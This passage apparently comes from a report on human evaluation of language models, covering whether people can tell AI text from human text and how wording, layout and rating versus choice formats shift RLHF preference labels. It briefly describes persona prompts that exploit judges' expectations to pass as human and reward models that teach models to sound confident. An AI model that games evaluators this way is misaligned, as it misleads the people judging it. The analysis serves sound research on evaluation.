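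The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. One group read advice about what to look for, such as repetition and factual errors. A second practiced on three texts and saw the correct answers with explanations. The third practiced on pairs of human and machine texts. From the published accuracy figures, we can work out how often each group called each kind of text human.

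| Training | Human texts judged human | GPT-3 texts judged human | Correct answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 50% | 0.0 |
| Advice | 65% | 61% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Single examples | 61% | 50% | 55% | 0.3 |
| Paired examples | 56% | 50% | 53% | 0.15 |

Only the single examples significantly improved workers' accuracy, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Both single and paired examples cut GPT-3's pass rate from 64% to 50%, but the pairs also made workers more suspicious of human texts, so less of that drop came from telling human and machine texts apart.

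These 2021 results concern models that are long out of date, but later studies also found that most people are poor at this task. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, found accuracy clearly above chance in only two of 24 results on text. One of the two, an accuracy of 85%, came from a study that had warned participants their chat partner might be an AI.

Long experience can matter far more than a few minutes of training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people who often used language models for writing to label 300 articles. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or edited to seem more human. A vote of five is more accurate than a typical individual, but voting doesn't help if the judges are only guessing.

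Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy. Their judges saw a few short messages, while Russell and colleagues' readers saw whole articles, which contain more of the wording and structure that reveal a model. General chatbot use may also teach people less than using a model to write. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at spotting GPT-5's responses, but only when they were asked which response was AI.

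### What a pass shows

Jones and Bergen make a good case that passing the test is evidence of human-like behavior. In a three-party test, the machine has to seem more human than the person it is compared with about half the time, so seeming plausible isn't enough. ELIZA could not do this, but models with the persona prompt did it with two groups of judges and in 15-minute conversations. Segersven and Henttonen add that taking part fluently in a community's conversation normally requires knowledge that people gain only by living in that community.

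The opposing argument is that judges compare a machine with their expectations, which may be wrong. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, and the Finnish judges took slang as a sign of a human. A prompt that exploits these expectations can raise the pass rate without making the machine behave more like the people it competes with. On this view, a pass shows what particular judges will accept as human under particular rules.

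Judges may fail because the human and machine texts really are alike, or because the texts differ and people miss the differences. To test which explanation is right, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typos and punctuation. It separated GPT-5's responses from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself, acting as a judge, had a d-prime of about 2. Yan and colleagues likewise found that a computer could classify teammates accurately from conversations in which people had done no better than chance.

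In both studies the machine's writing differed measurably from people's, so the human judgments are evidence of what people notice, not that the behavior is the same. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is pleasant company may not care about differences in punctuation, but a researcher who uses a model in place of human participants would need to know that its answers differ from theirs, even if no reader can tell.

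## How instructions and question wording change preference labels

Human-likeness judgments usually serve only to score a model, but developers often also train models on preference labels, which record people's choices between responses. They then collect more labels to see whether the training worked.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used labels in both ways at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It gives every response a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how many people will prefer one response to the other:

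share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead for A predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. The researchers trained language models with these scores. To compare the models, they had crowdworkers chat with two at once and counted how often the workers chose each model's responses.

The wording of a question can affect both how a model is trained and how it scores on the final test. Suppose people favor confident answers more when asked which answer is "more helpful" than when asked which answer they would rely on. If the training labels come from the "more helpful" question, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and the language model learns to sound confident. If the final test asks the same question, sounding confident also raises the model's test score.

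### Two ways to judge the same path

Wording effects are hard to measure with chatbot responses because nobody knows what the labels should have been. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by first teaching people a scoring rule. Participants steered a vehicle around a grid. They lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Since the researchers knew the points, they could calculate which path people would choose under different ways of judging.

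One way is by partial return, the total points the vehicle earns along the path. Another is by regret, which measures how far the path falls short of the best the vehicle could have done. When every move has a predictable result,

regret = best possible score from the start − (points earned on the path + best possible further score from its end)

If the vehicle starts five moves from the destination and can collect each coin only once, its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45.

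| Path | Partial return | Best further score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three moves away from the destination, collecting two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 45 − 41 = 4 |
| B: three moves toward the destination, no coins | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

Path A has the higher partial return, while path B has the lower regret. The formula for reward models predicts that 88% of people will choose A if they judge by partial return, and 2% if they judge by regret.

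Most RLHF methods assume that people choose by partial return. If people choose B because it shows better driving, these methods must attribute the choice to something else, perhaps a dislike of coins.

### Displaying a number, teaching a rule and changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward one rule or the other. In the first experiment, they showed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback.

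In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

The table shows how often people chose the path that the intended rule favored.

| Change to the study | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
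|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
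| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a number had a large effect, but a real study could not do this because researchers would need to know people's values in advance. Training also worked within the same game. However, the trained groups also saw a different question, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so the training alone may have had a smaller effect.

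Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect, probably because people already judged mostly by regret. In the control group, 70% of choices matched regret and 55% matched partial return.

Training in regret also failed to carry over to a new spaceship game with different scoring. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired participants out. Participants trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for training to improve them.

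In a follow-up with 10 people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. They reused the question about decision-making and added a new one, but neither significantly increased agreement with its intended rule. The new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was supposed to make people count where the vehicle ended up, including by luck. Instead, it made their choices fit regret, which ignores luck, significantly better. Researchers evidently can't predict a question's effect reliably from their own reading of it.

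The wording results are also less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Nine people per group supplied about 440 labels, and the tests treated each label as independent even though one person's choices tend to be alike. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. Such uneven exclusions can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

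The researchers then used each set of labels to learn a scoring rule and tested how well a vehicle drove when following it. Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control question did. Training people in partial return led to it less often than the control, even though their labels matched that rule better. The learning method needed more pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and adding 50 artificial ones improved the driving. Making labels fit the assumed rule is therefore not enough if the comparisons leave out information the method needs.

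### What carries over to language models

The partial return and regret rules can produce different labels only when people judge part of a longer process. Labels for language models usually concern single responses, where this difference largely disappears, so the 10-point shift can't be used to estimate the size of wording effects in chatbot data. Chatbot responses also have no known score to check the labels against.

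The experiments show that people who have learned the same goals can give different labels depending on the question they are asked. The specific difference between the rules may also matter for language models that carry out long tasks. People asked about outcomes would prefer a model that fixed a program by a lucky guess over one that investigated carefully but ran out of time. Asking them about the models' decisions instead would reverse that preference.

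### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the layout of a labeling task affects the labels people give to text. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task that differed only in how the questions were arranged, and collected three labels per tweet in each version. All the annotators read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and labeled tweets from the same set of 3,000.

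The researchers then trained a separate set of models based on BERT, a 2018 language model, on the labels from each version. The last two columns give the models' accuracy on new tweets with labels from all five versions, averaged so that tweets with and without the label count equally.

| Version of the task | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
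|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

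The layout changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labeled hate speech by up to 6.7. Showing both categories on a single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the categories together may have made them focus on the differences. Kern and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and regret not including a version with the buttons reversed.

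The size of question-order effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second. In the new experiment, switching the order for each tweet made a difference of only 1.4 points.

The differences in the labels carried over to the models trained on them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models trained on the single-screen labels agreed with models trained on the other four versions at 0.68 to 0.75 about offensive language, while the models trained on those four versions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. For hate speech, no version stood out.

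However, models did not do better when their training and test labels came from the same version, so this experiment provides no evidence that matching effects in the training and test labels reinforce each other. The test labels did affect scores on their own, since models for offensive language scored below average when tested on the single-screen labels.

Kern and colleagues call these effects annotation sensitivity and describe two ways to interpret them. If every tweet has one correct label, the differences between versions are errors. The versions may instead be equally valid, in which case changing the screen changes what the model learns to detect. The second interpretation is more plausible for hate speech than for a task like counting the words in a tweet.

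### What guidelines tell annotators to weigh, ignore and skip

The instructions behind real preference datasets differ far more than those five screens did. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

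*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons with several pages of guidelines. Annotators rank responses by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes before factual accuracy. Annotators also weigh how much an error matters. If the question is who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament, a response with the right winner but the wrong date and city ranks above one that gets only the winner wrong.

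The guidelines tell annotators to ignore small typos, length and complexity in most cases, but to use them to break ties, slightly preferring the shorter response. Annotators should skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, unsafe content, copyrighted text and information from after July 2024. This applies whatever the user's purpose, so they also skip a novelist's question about how a character could build a bomb. A reward model trained only on these labels has little direct evidence of how people would want a chatbot to handle such requests.

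*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) requires annotators to rate helpfulness only by how well the response solves the user's problem, disregarding harm and ethics.

The "helpful" labels in these three datasets measure different things because the annotators' instructions differ. If a model briefly refused to explain how to make a weapon, an annotator for Safe RLHF-V would give the refusal the lowest helpfulness rating, a HelpSteer3 annotator would skip the request, and one of Anthropic's crowdworkers would decide whether refusing was helpful.

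Detailed guidelines may make labels more consistent, but we can't tell from these datasets. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But they first kept only the three most similar labels for each comparison and discarded comparisons with large disagreements, so the figure would have been high even with weaker guidelines.

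### Whether changing the guidelines changes the labels

Some direct evidence comes from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which people judged which of two responses was better in general, which was more helpful and which was safer. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used these labels to infer which of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", took priority when two conflicted, and ranked the principles for each question. Compared with the general question, the helpfulness question reversed the order of 25.6% of pairs of principles, and the safety question reversed 32.1%.

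Asking about a narrower quality clearly changed which principles the labels favored. Buyl and colleagues also conclude that people answering the general question gave priority to helpfulness. This is possible, but the difference between the two percentages is within the margin of error.

HelpSteer3 offers weaker evidence. Its guidelines for programming tasks also included checking that code had enough comments and followed standard styles. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their explanations for programming tasks and 31.3% for general ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra guidelines, but the tasks and annotators also differed.

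The companies that managed the annotators may also have influenced the labels. Scale AI's annotators often called one response clearly better, while Translated's annotators, who labeled the non-English tasks, more often rated the two responses as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the non-English tasks were easier and produced more similar responses.

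The wording of a question can also affect the data by changing how a conversation continues. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful of two responses, which then became part of the conversation. This led conversations in an increasingly harmful direction, which Bai and colleagues believe made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend having people choose the better response instead, which still ranks the two.

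### The discretion that vague principles leave

Instructions that use words such as "helpful" and "harmless" leave annotators to decide what to do when these conflict. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion". If someone asks about a headache, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" follows a principle of referring people to experts, so an annotator who has to choose one decides which principle matters more.

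To measure this discretion, the researchers had GPT-4o judge which response better followed each of the 21 principles. In Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles conflicted for 15–20% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, either no principle favored a response or all those that did favored the same one. Where the principles favored only one response, people chose the other in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF's general labels.

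Buyl and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call those choices arbitrary. The annotators had not received this list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what the principles required. GPT-4o's choices went against the agreed answer less than 1% of the time, but that result largely compares the model with itself. The figures measure how often people's labels differ from GPT-4o's interpretation of this particular list.

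Reward models trained on the labels learned much of the annotators' order of priorities. In Anthropic's data, two such models put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the annotators. Two language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44% of the pairs, about as many as before the training. The researchers got the language models' figures by asking them which response was better, so the models' own writing might follow the annotators' priorities more closely.

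### Removing noise or replacing values

Detailed instructions are meant to get all annotators to answer the same question, instead of each deciding what "helpful" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that their methods change only how people express their underlying goals, not the goals themselves.

That distinction is clear in their game because the researchers supplied the goals as points before anyone compared paths. Guidelines for labeling chatbot responses often combine goals with a method of comparison. Telling annotators to consider how serious an error is may help them apply a value they already hold, but telling them to prefer the shorter of two tied responses gives them a value they may not share.

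People will also follow a rule they only partly accept. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average rating was 4.2 among those trained in partial return and 6.3 among those trained in regret, yet in both groups about three-quarters of choices matched the rule. High agreement among trained annotators may therefore reflect how well they learned the instructions, and is weak evidence that they share the values behind them.

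Longer guidelines can't eliminate judgment. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that annotators must interpret principles in each borderline case because the principles don't specify how to trade one off against another. Even under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators are to use their own judgment when tied responses are the same length. Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also need discretion to apply general principles to particular cases. They want developers to record and review how annotators use this discretion, as courts do with judges.

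Outsiders can rarely check how much a designer's choices shaped a label. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, and argue that its built-in norms are hard to scrutinize because companies disclose too little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

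Detailed instructions make preference labels more valid when developers claim that a model meets a written standard, because annotators learn the standard from them. If the claim is instead that a model gives people what they want, a rule such as preferring shorter responses can introduce a method effect, meaning that the labels partly reflect the rule instead of annotators' own preferences. The rule also makes annotators agree more, which can hide this effect. This matters less when annotators have no settled opinion and would otherwise have given a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot.

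## How ratings and choices give different preference labels

Annotators who follow the same guidelines can still give different preference labels if some score each response separately and others choose between two. A rating is a score for one response, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. For a choice, people see two responses together and pick the one they prefer, or call a tie if the task allows it.

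### How a rating becomes a choice

To compare the formats, researchers convert ratings into choices. The response with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. Suppose someone would rate responses A, B and C at exactly 5.4, 4.6 and 4.4 on a 1-to-7 scale, but the scale only allows whole numbers.

| Pair | Exact opinions | Ratings | Label from ratings | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
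| A and B | 5.4 and 4.6 | 5 and 5 | Tie | A |
| B and C | 4.6 and 4.4 | 5 and 4 | B | B |
| A and C | 5.4 and 4.4 | 5 and 4 | A | A |

A and B get the same rating despite a gap of 0.8, while B and C get different ratings despite a gap of only 0.2. A forced choice correctly ranks A above B, but it records B's narrow win over C the same way as A's clear win over C. If this person's opinions vary a little from day to day, the label for B and C could easily reverse in either format.

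As with similarity ratings, people also use the scale differently, a problem that choices avoid.

### How often the two formats disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They recruited 26 online workers to judge 500 pairs of responses. Half of the workers rated each response from 1 to 7, and the other half chose between the two responses in each pair. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers into one label. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks, for about 42,000 pairs.

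Ratings and choices gave different labels for 59.4% of the human pairs and 58% of the AI pairs. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures. The table shows the human results as percentages of all pairs.

| | Choices favor response 1 | Choices tie | Choices favor response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings favor response 1 | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Ratings tie | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Ratings favor response 2 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

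Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs.

The number of ties depended on details of the study. The tie button on the choice screen was labeled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which probably discouraged people from pressing it. GPT-3.5 had no tie option when choosing between responses, so the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses.

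### How much of the disagreement could be noise

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting it as half a match when one side chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Scored the same way, the human ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two formats therefore matched about as well as one worker matched three others using the same format.

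Under this half-credit score, a worker who answered "tie" every time would have reached about 65%, so neither figure is evidence of much agreement. The comparison also doesn't prove that the formats measure the same thing. A label combining three people's answers should be less noisy than one person's answer, so if noise were the only source of disagreement, the two formats should have matched somewhat better than they did.

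Noise could explain the opposite winners. Both formats picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they picked the same one in 66% of those. Suppose each format picks the better response 78% of the time and the errors are independent. The two formats then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66

An error rate of 22% is plausible here because the responses were close in quality. They all came from the same model, and workers rated about 80% of them above the middle of the scale. Where the two formats gave opposite preferences, the responses' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where the formats agreed. A single worker's rating typically differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points.

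Bansal and colleagues found that the rate of disagreement hardly changed when they combined different sets of three workers, and concluded that the result was robust. But random errors also produce a steady rate across 500 pairs.

In another, more informative experiment, they had people rate both responses side by side on the same 1-to-7 scale, and compared these ratings with those from people who saw each response alone. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of pairs, about as often as ratings and choices did. Bansal and colleagues think people judge different qualities when they see two responses together. That may be true, but two noisy sets of ratings would disagree often even if people judged the same qualities both times.

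Repeated measurements could separate the two explanations. The same people would rate and choose between the same responses, do both tasks again some days later, and use the formats in random order. For each pair, researchers would compare the difference in ratings with the strength of the choice, then correct for noise:

corrected correlation = correlation between formats / √(repeat correlation for ratings × repeat correlation for choices)

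If repeated ratings correlate at 0.5 and repeated choices at 0.6, noise alone would limit the correlation between the two formats to about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.55 would mean that the formats measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.4 would rise to only 0.73 when corrected for noise, which would point to a real difference between them.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, then judged them again three days later. They favored the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but people changed their minds in about a third of cases, so labels from two formats could differ about that often through noise alone.

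### The same people using both formats

Bansal and colleagues used different workers for each format, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two groups. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had the same annotators do both tasks. They rated two responses on a five-point scale and then had to choose one, unless both were too poor to compare. The strength of their choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

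That figure is probably too high to apply to separate studies. Annotators gave their ratings and choices in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent, and the researchers removed outlying choices and pairs with wide disagreement. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs that had equal helpfulness ratings. A coarse rating scale would be expected to hide such differences.

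When the same people use the formats on separate occasions, agreement can be much lower. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators score machine translations separately in 2023 and choose between them in 2024. The same three people judged each translation both times. The two formats gave the same preference for only about 55% of pairs, which came from translation systems deliberately matched for similar quality.

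In this study, choices produced ties in 16–19% of pairs, and scores produced ties in about 7%. Translators marked each error and its severity, and the researchers calculated a score from the marks, which gave a finer scale than picking from a few numbers. Separate scoring therefore produces many ties only when the scale is coarse. When the scale is very fine, a trivial difference in score is enough to make one translation the winner, for example when a translator marks a mistake in one translation and overlooks the same mistake in the other.

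Disagreement about single translations mostly canceled out when the researchers ranked whole systems. Ratings and choices favored the same system in nine of ten comparisons. In the tenth, the difference measured by choices was small enough to be due to chance.

### What people pay attention to

Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their answers for 50 pairs of responses. They conclude that people rate denser responses higher but favor accuracy when choosing. However, their main example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling" that followed a long list of rules, and both responses broke some of them. Two of the three people choosing preferred the longer, livelier response, and one called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". The raters penalized the longer response for breaking the rules, giving it a 2 and the shorter one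 a 4.

Someone who sees a single response can only check it against the instructions, while someone who sees two also notices how the responses differ. That would explain the example, but so would a difference in taste between the few people in each group. It would be better evidence if the same people explained their judgments in both formats.

### When the test uses the same format as the training

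Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects which model seems best. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People compared these responses, and randomly selected Alpaca responses, with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The researchers included the random responses to see how much each reward model helped.

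When people made choices, the random responses won 33.9% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Selection by the ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the choice-trained one to 45.1%. The table shows these gains in percentage points, along with the gains when people gave ratings.

| Format of the human test | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
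|---|---|---|
| Choices | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer who tested with choices would conclude that choices are much better than ratings for training, while one who tested with ratings would see almost no difference.

The human results don't establish that each training format does best when people evaluate in that same format. With 553 instructions, chance can move each win rate by up to about 4 points either way, so a difference of 0.7 points under ratings could easily be due to chance. Ties also shrink the gap between two models because they count as half a win for each. So the lead under choices may have disappeared under ratings because of chance and the ties produced by a coarse scale, even if what people valued didn't change.

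The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different type of reward model. Training on choices won by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 judged by choices, and training on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when it judged by ratings. Using the same format for training and judging still gave an advantage when the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models by the same method.

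Random noise can't easily explain this reversal, because a reward model that learned from noisier labels should do worse on both tests. More likely, GPT-3.5 favored somewhat different qualities in each format, and the reward models learned these preferences. The experiment on hate-speech labels in five screen layouts did not find this reinforcing effect. But here GPT-3.5, an AI model from 2023, supplied both the training labels and the test judgments, so the effect may not apply to people.

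### Newer language models as judges

Studies of newer AI judges have found the same gap between formats. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different scores. When it chose between the two responses, 3.9% tied. Where the scores tied but a reference label favored one response, GPT-5's choices matched the label 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that did not show up in its scores.

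Choices can also magnify differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told four open models to judge only whether responses followed formatting instructions. The responses in each pair followed them equally well but differed in style. When the models scored the responses, they correctly gave both the same score in 85–93% of pairs. When they chose between the responses, they declared a tie in 2–7%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. This reversed 35% of choices but 9% of verdicts based on scores.

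These results are consistent if choosing between responses makes judges more sensitive to any difference, whether in quality or style. A choice that breaks a tie in ratings is useful when one response is better at what the test is meant to measure. When neither is better, the choice reflects something else, such as a preference for confident wording. That preference is a method effect if the test is meant to measure accuracy, but it may be a valid part of the result if the test is meant to measure which response people like.

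A coarse scale explains only part of the conflict. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores and choices from Llama-3.1-70B conflicted on 23% of pairs. They reduced the rate to 15% by using a finer scale and averaging over all the scores the model was likely to give. Some of the remaining conflict may be noise, since *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that at least one in five AI ratings differed from the judge's most common rating of the same response.

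*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most of an AI judge's inconsistency comes from comparing responses that are close in quality, and that these comparisons often matter least for ranking models because the responses are so close. The translation results support this. Close pairs matter more when a developer uses the labels to pick one response from many similar ones, as Bansal and colleagues did.

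### Expert judges of paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed matched comparison of ratings and choices. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in 612 pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

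| Measure | Choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Agreement on individual pairs (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total time for all experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

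Choices were more reliable on every measure. Part of their advantage in the whole rankings may come from the number of judgments, because for each quality an expert compared each painting with about 24 others but rated it only once. The figures for individual pairs don't benefit from averaging over many comparisons, and choices were clearly more reliable there too. However, the experts always gave ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they made choices. Also, about 15 experts could have rated the same paintings in the time one expert spent on choices, and averaging their ratings would have reduced noise too.

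When experts saw the same pair again during the choice task, they gave the same answer 78–93% of the time, compared with 68% for chatbot responses after three days. The rate may be higher because as few as ten other pairs separated the repeats, so experts could remember their answers, and because the paintings were chosen to range from poor to good.

Reliable choices could still misrepresent what people like. Checco and Demartini (2016) tested this in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*. About 600 online workers judged ten famous paintings in three ways: choosing between pairs, giving one to five stars, and assigning any number they liked. They then saw the three resulting rankings without being told which method had produced each. Excluding ties, 243 workers thought the ranking from their choices fit their preferences best, compared with 107 for stars and 98 for free numbers. Each method did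 better when it was used last, but the ranking from choices was the most popular in every order. However, choices had an advantage because each worker made 45 of them but gave only ten star ratings, and rating ten paintings on a five-star scale always leaves some tied.

### The case for combining the formats

Zhao and colleagues argue for using choices to put the paintings in order and ratings to place them on a scale. Choices alone can't show how good the paintings are, because a set of masterpieces and a set of poor paintings could produce equally clear rankings. Ratings alone are a weak guide to order, because the experts used the scale so differently. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

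To combine the formats, the researchers picked a few paintings rated around 2, 3 and 4 points on which the experts agreed most. They fixed the scores of these paintings as reference points and calculated the other scores from the choices. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the reference points. This shows that the scores don't depend much on the statistical method, but they could still be wrong. Both methods used the same choices and reference points, so any effect of the rating or choice format on that data would carry over to both sets of scores.

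The same argument applies to chatbots. People can prefer one model to another in most comparisons even though both give poor answers, and ratings would reveal this. There is less evidence that combining the formats produces better training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 labels and tested how often they identified the better of two responses. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the best trained on choices alone and 93.7% for one trained on ratings and then choices. Chance could explain an improvement this small.

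## Whether annotators have stable preferences to report

People who judged the same chatbot responses twice, three days apart, reversed their judgments about a third of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference to report, and that developers should find out whether one exists before deciding how to combine people's labels. The people who reversed their judgments may also have had a settled preference and sometimes misreported it.

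### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues tested this idea on PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They then judged the most likely reason for each difference.

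| Kind of label | What it reflects | Example | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only the need to answer | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
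| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully formed | A response agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

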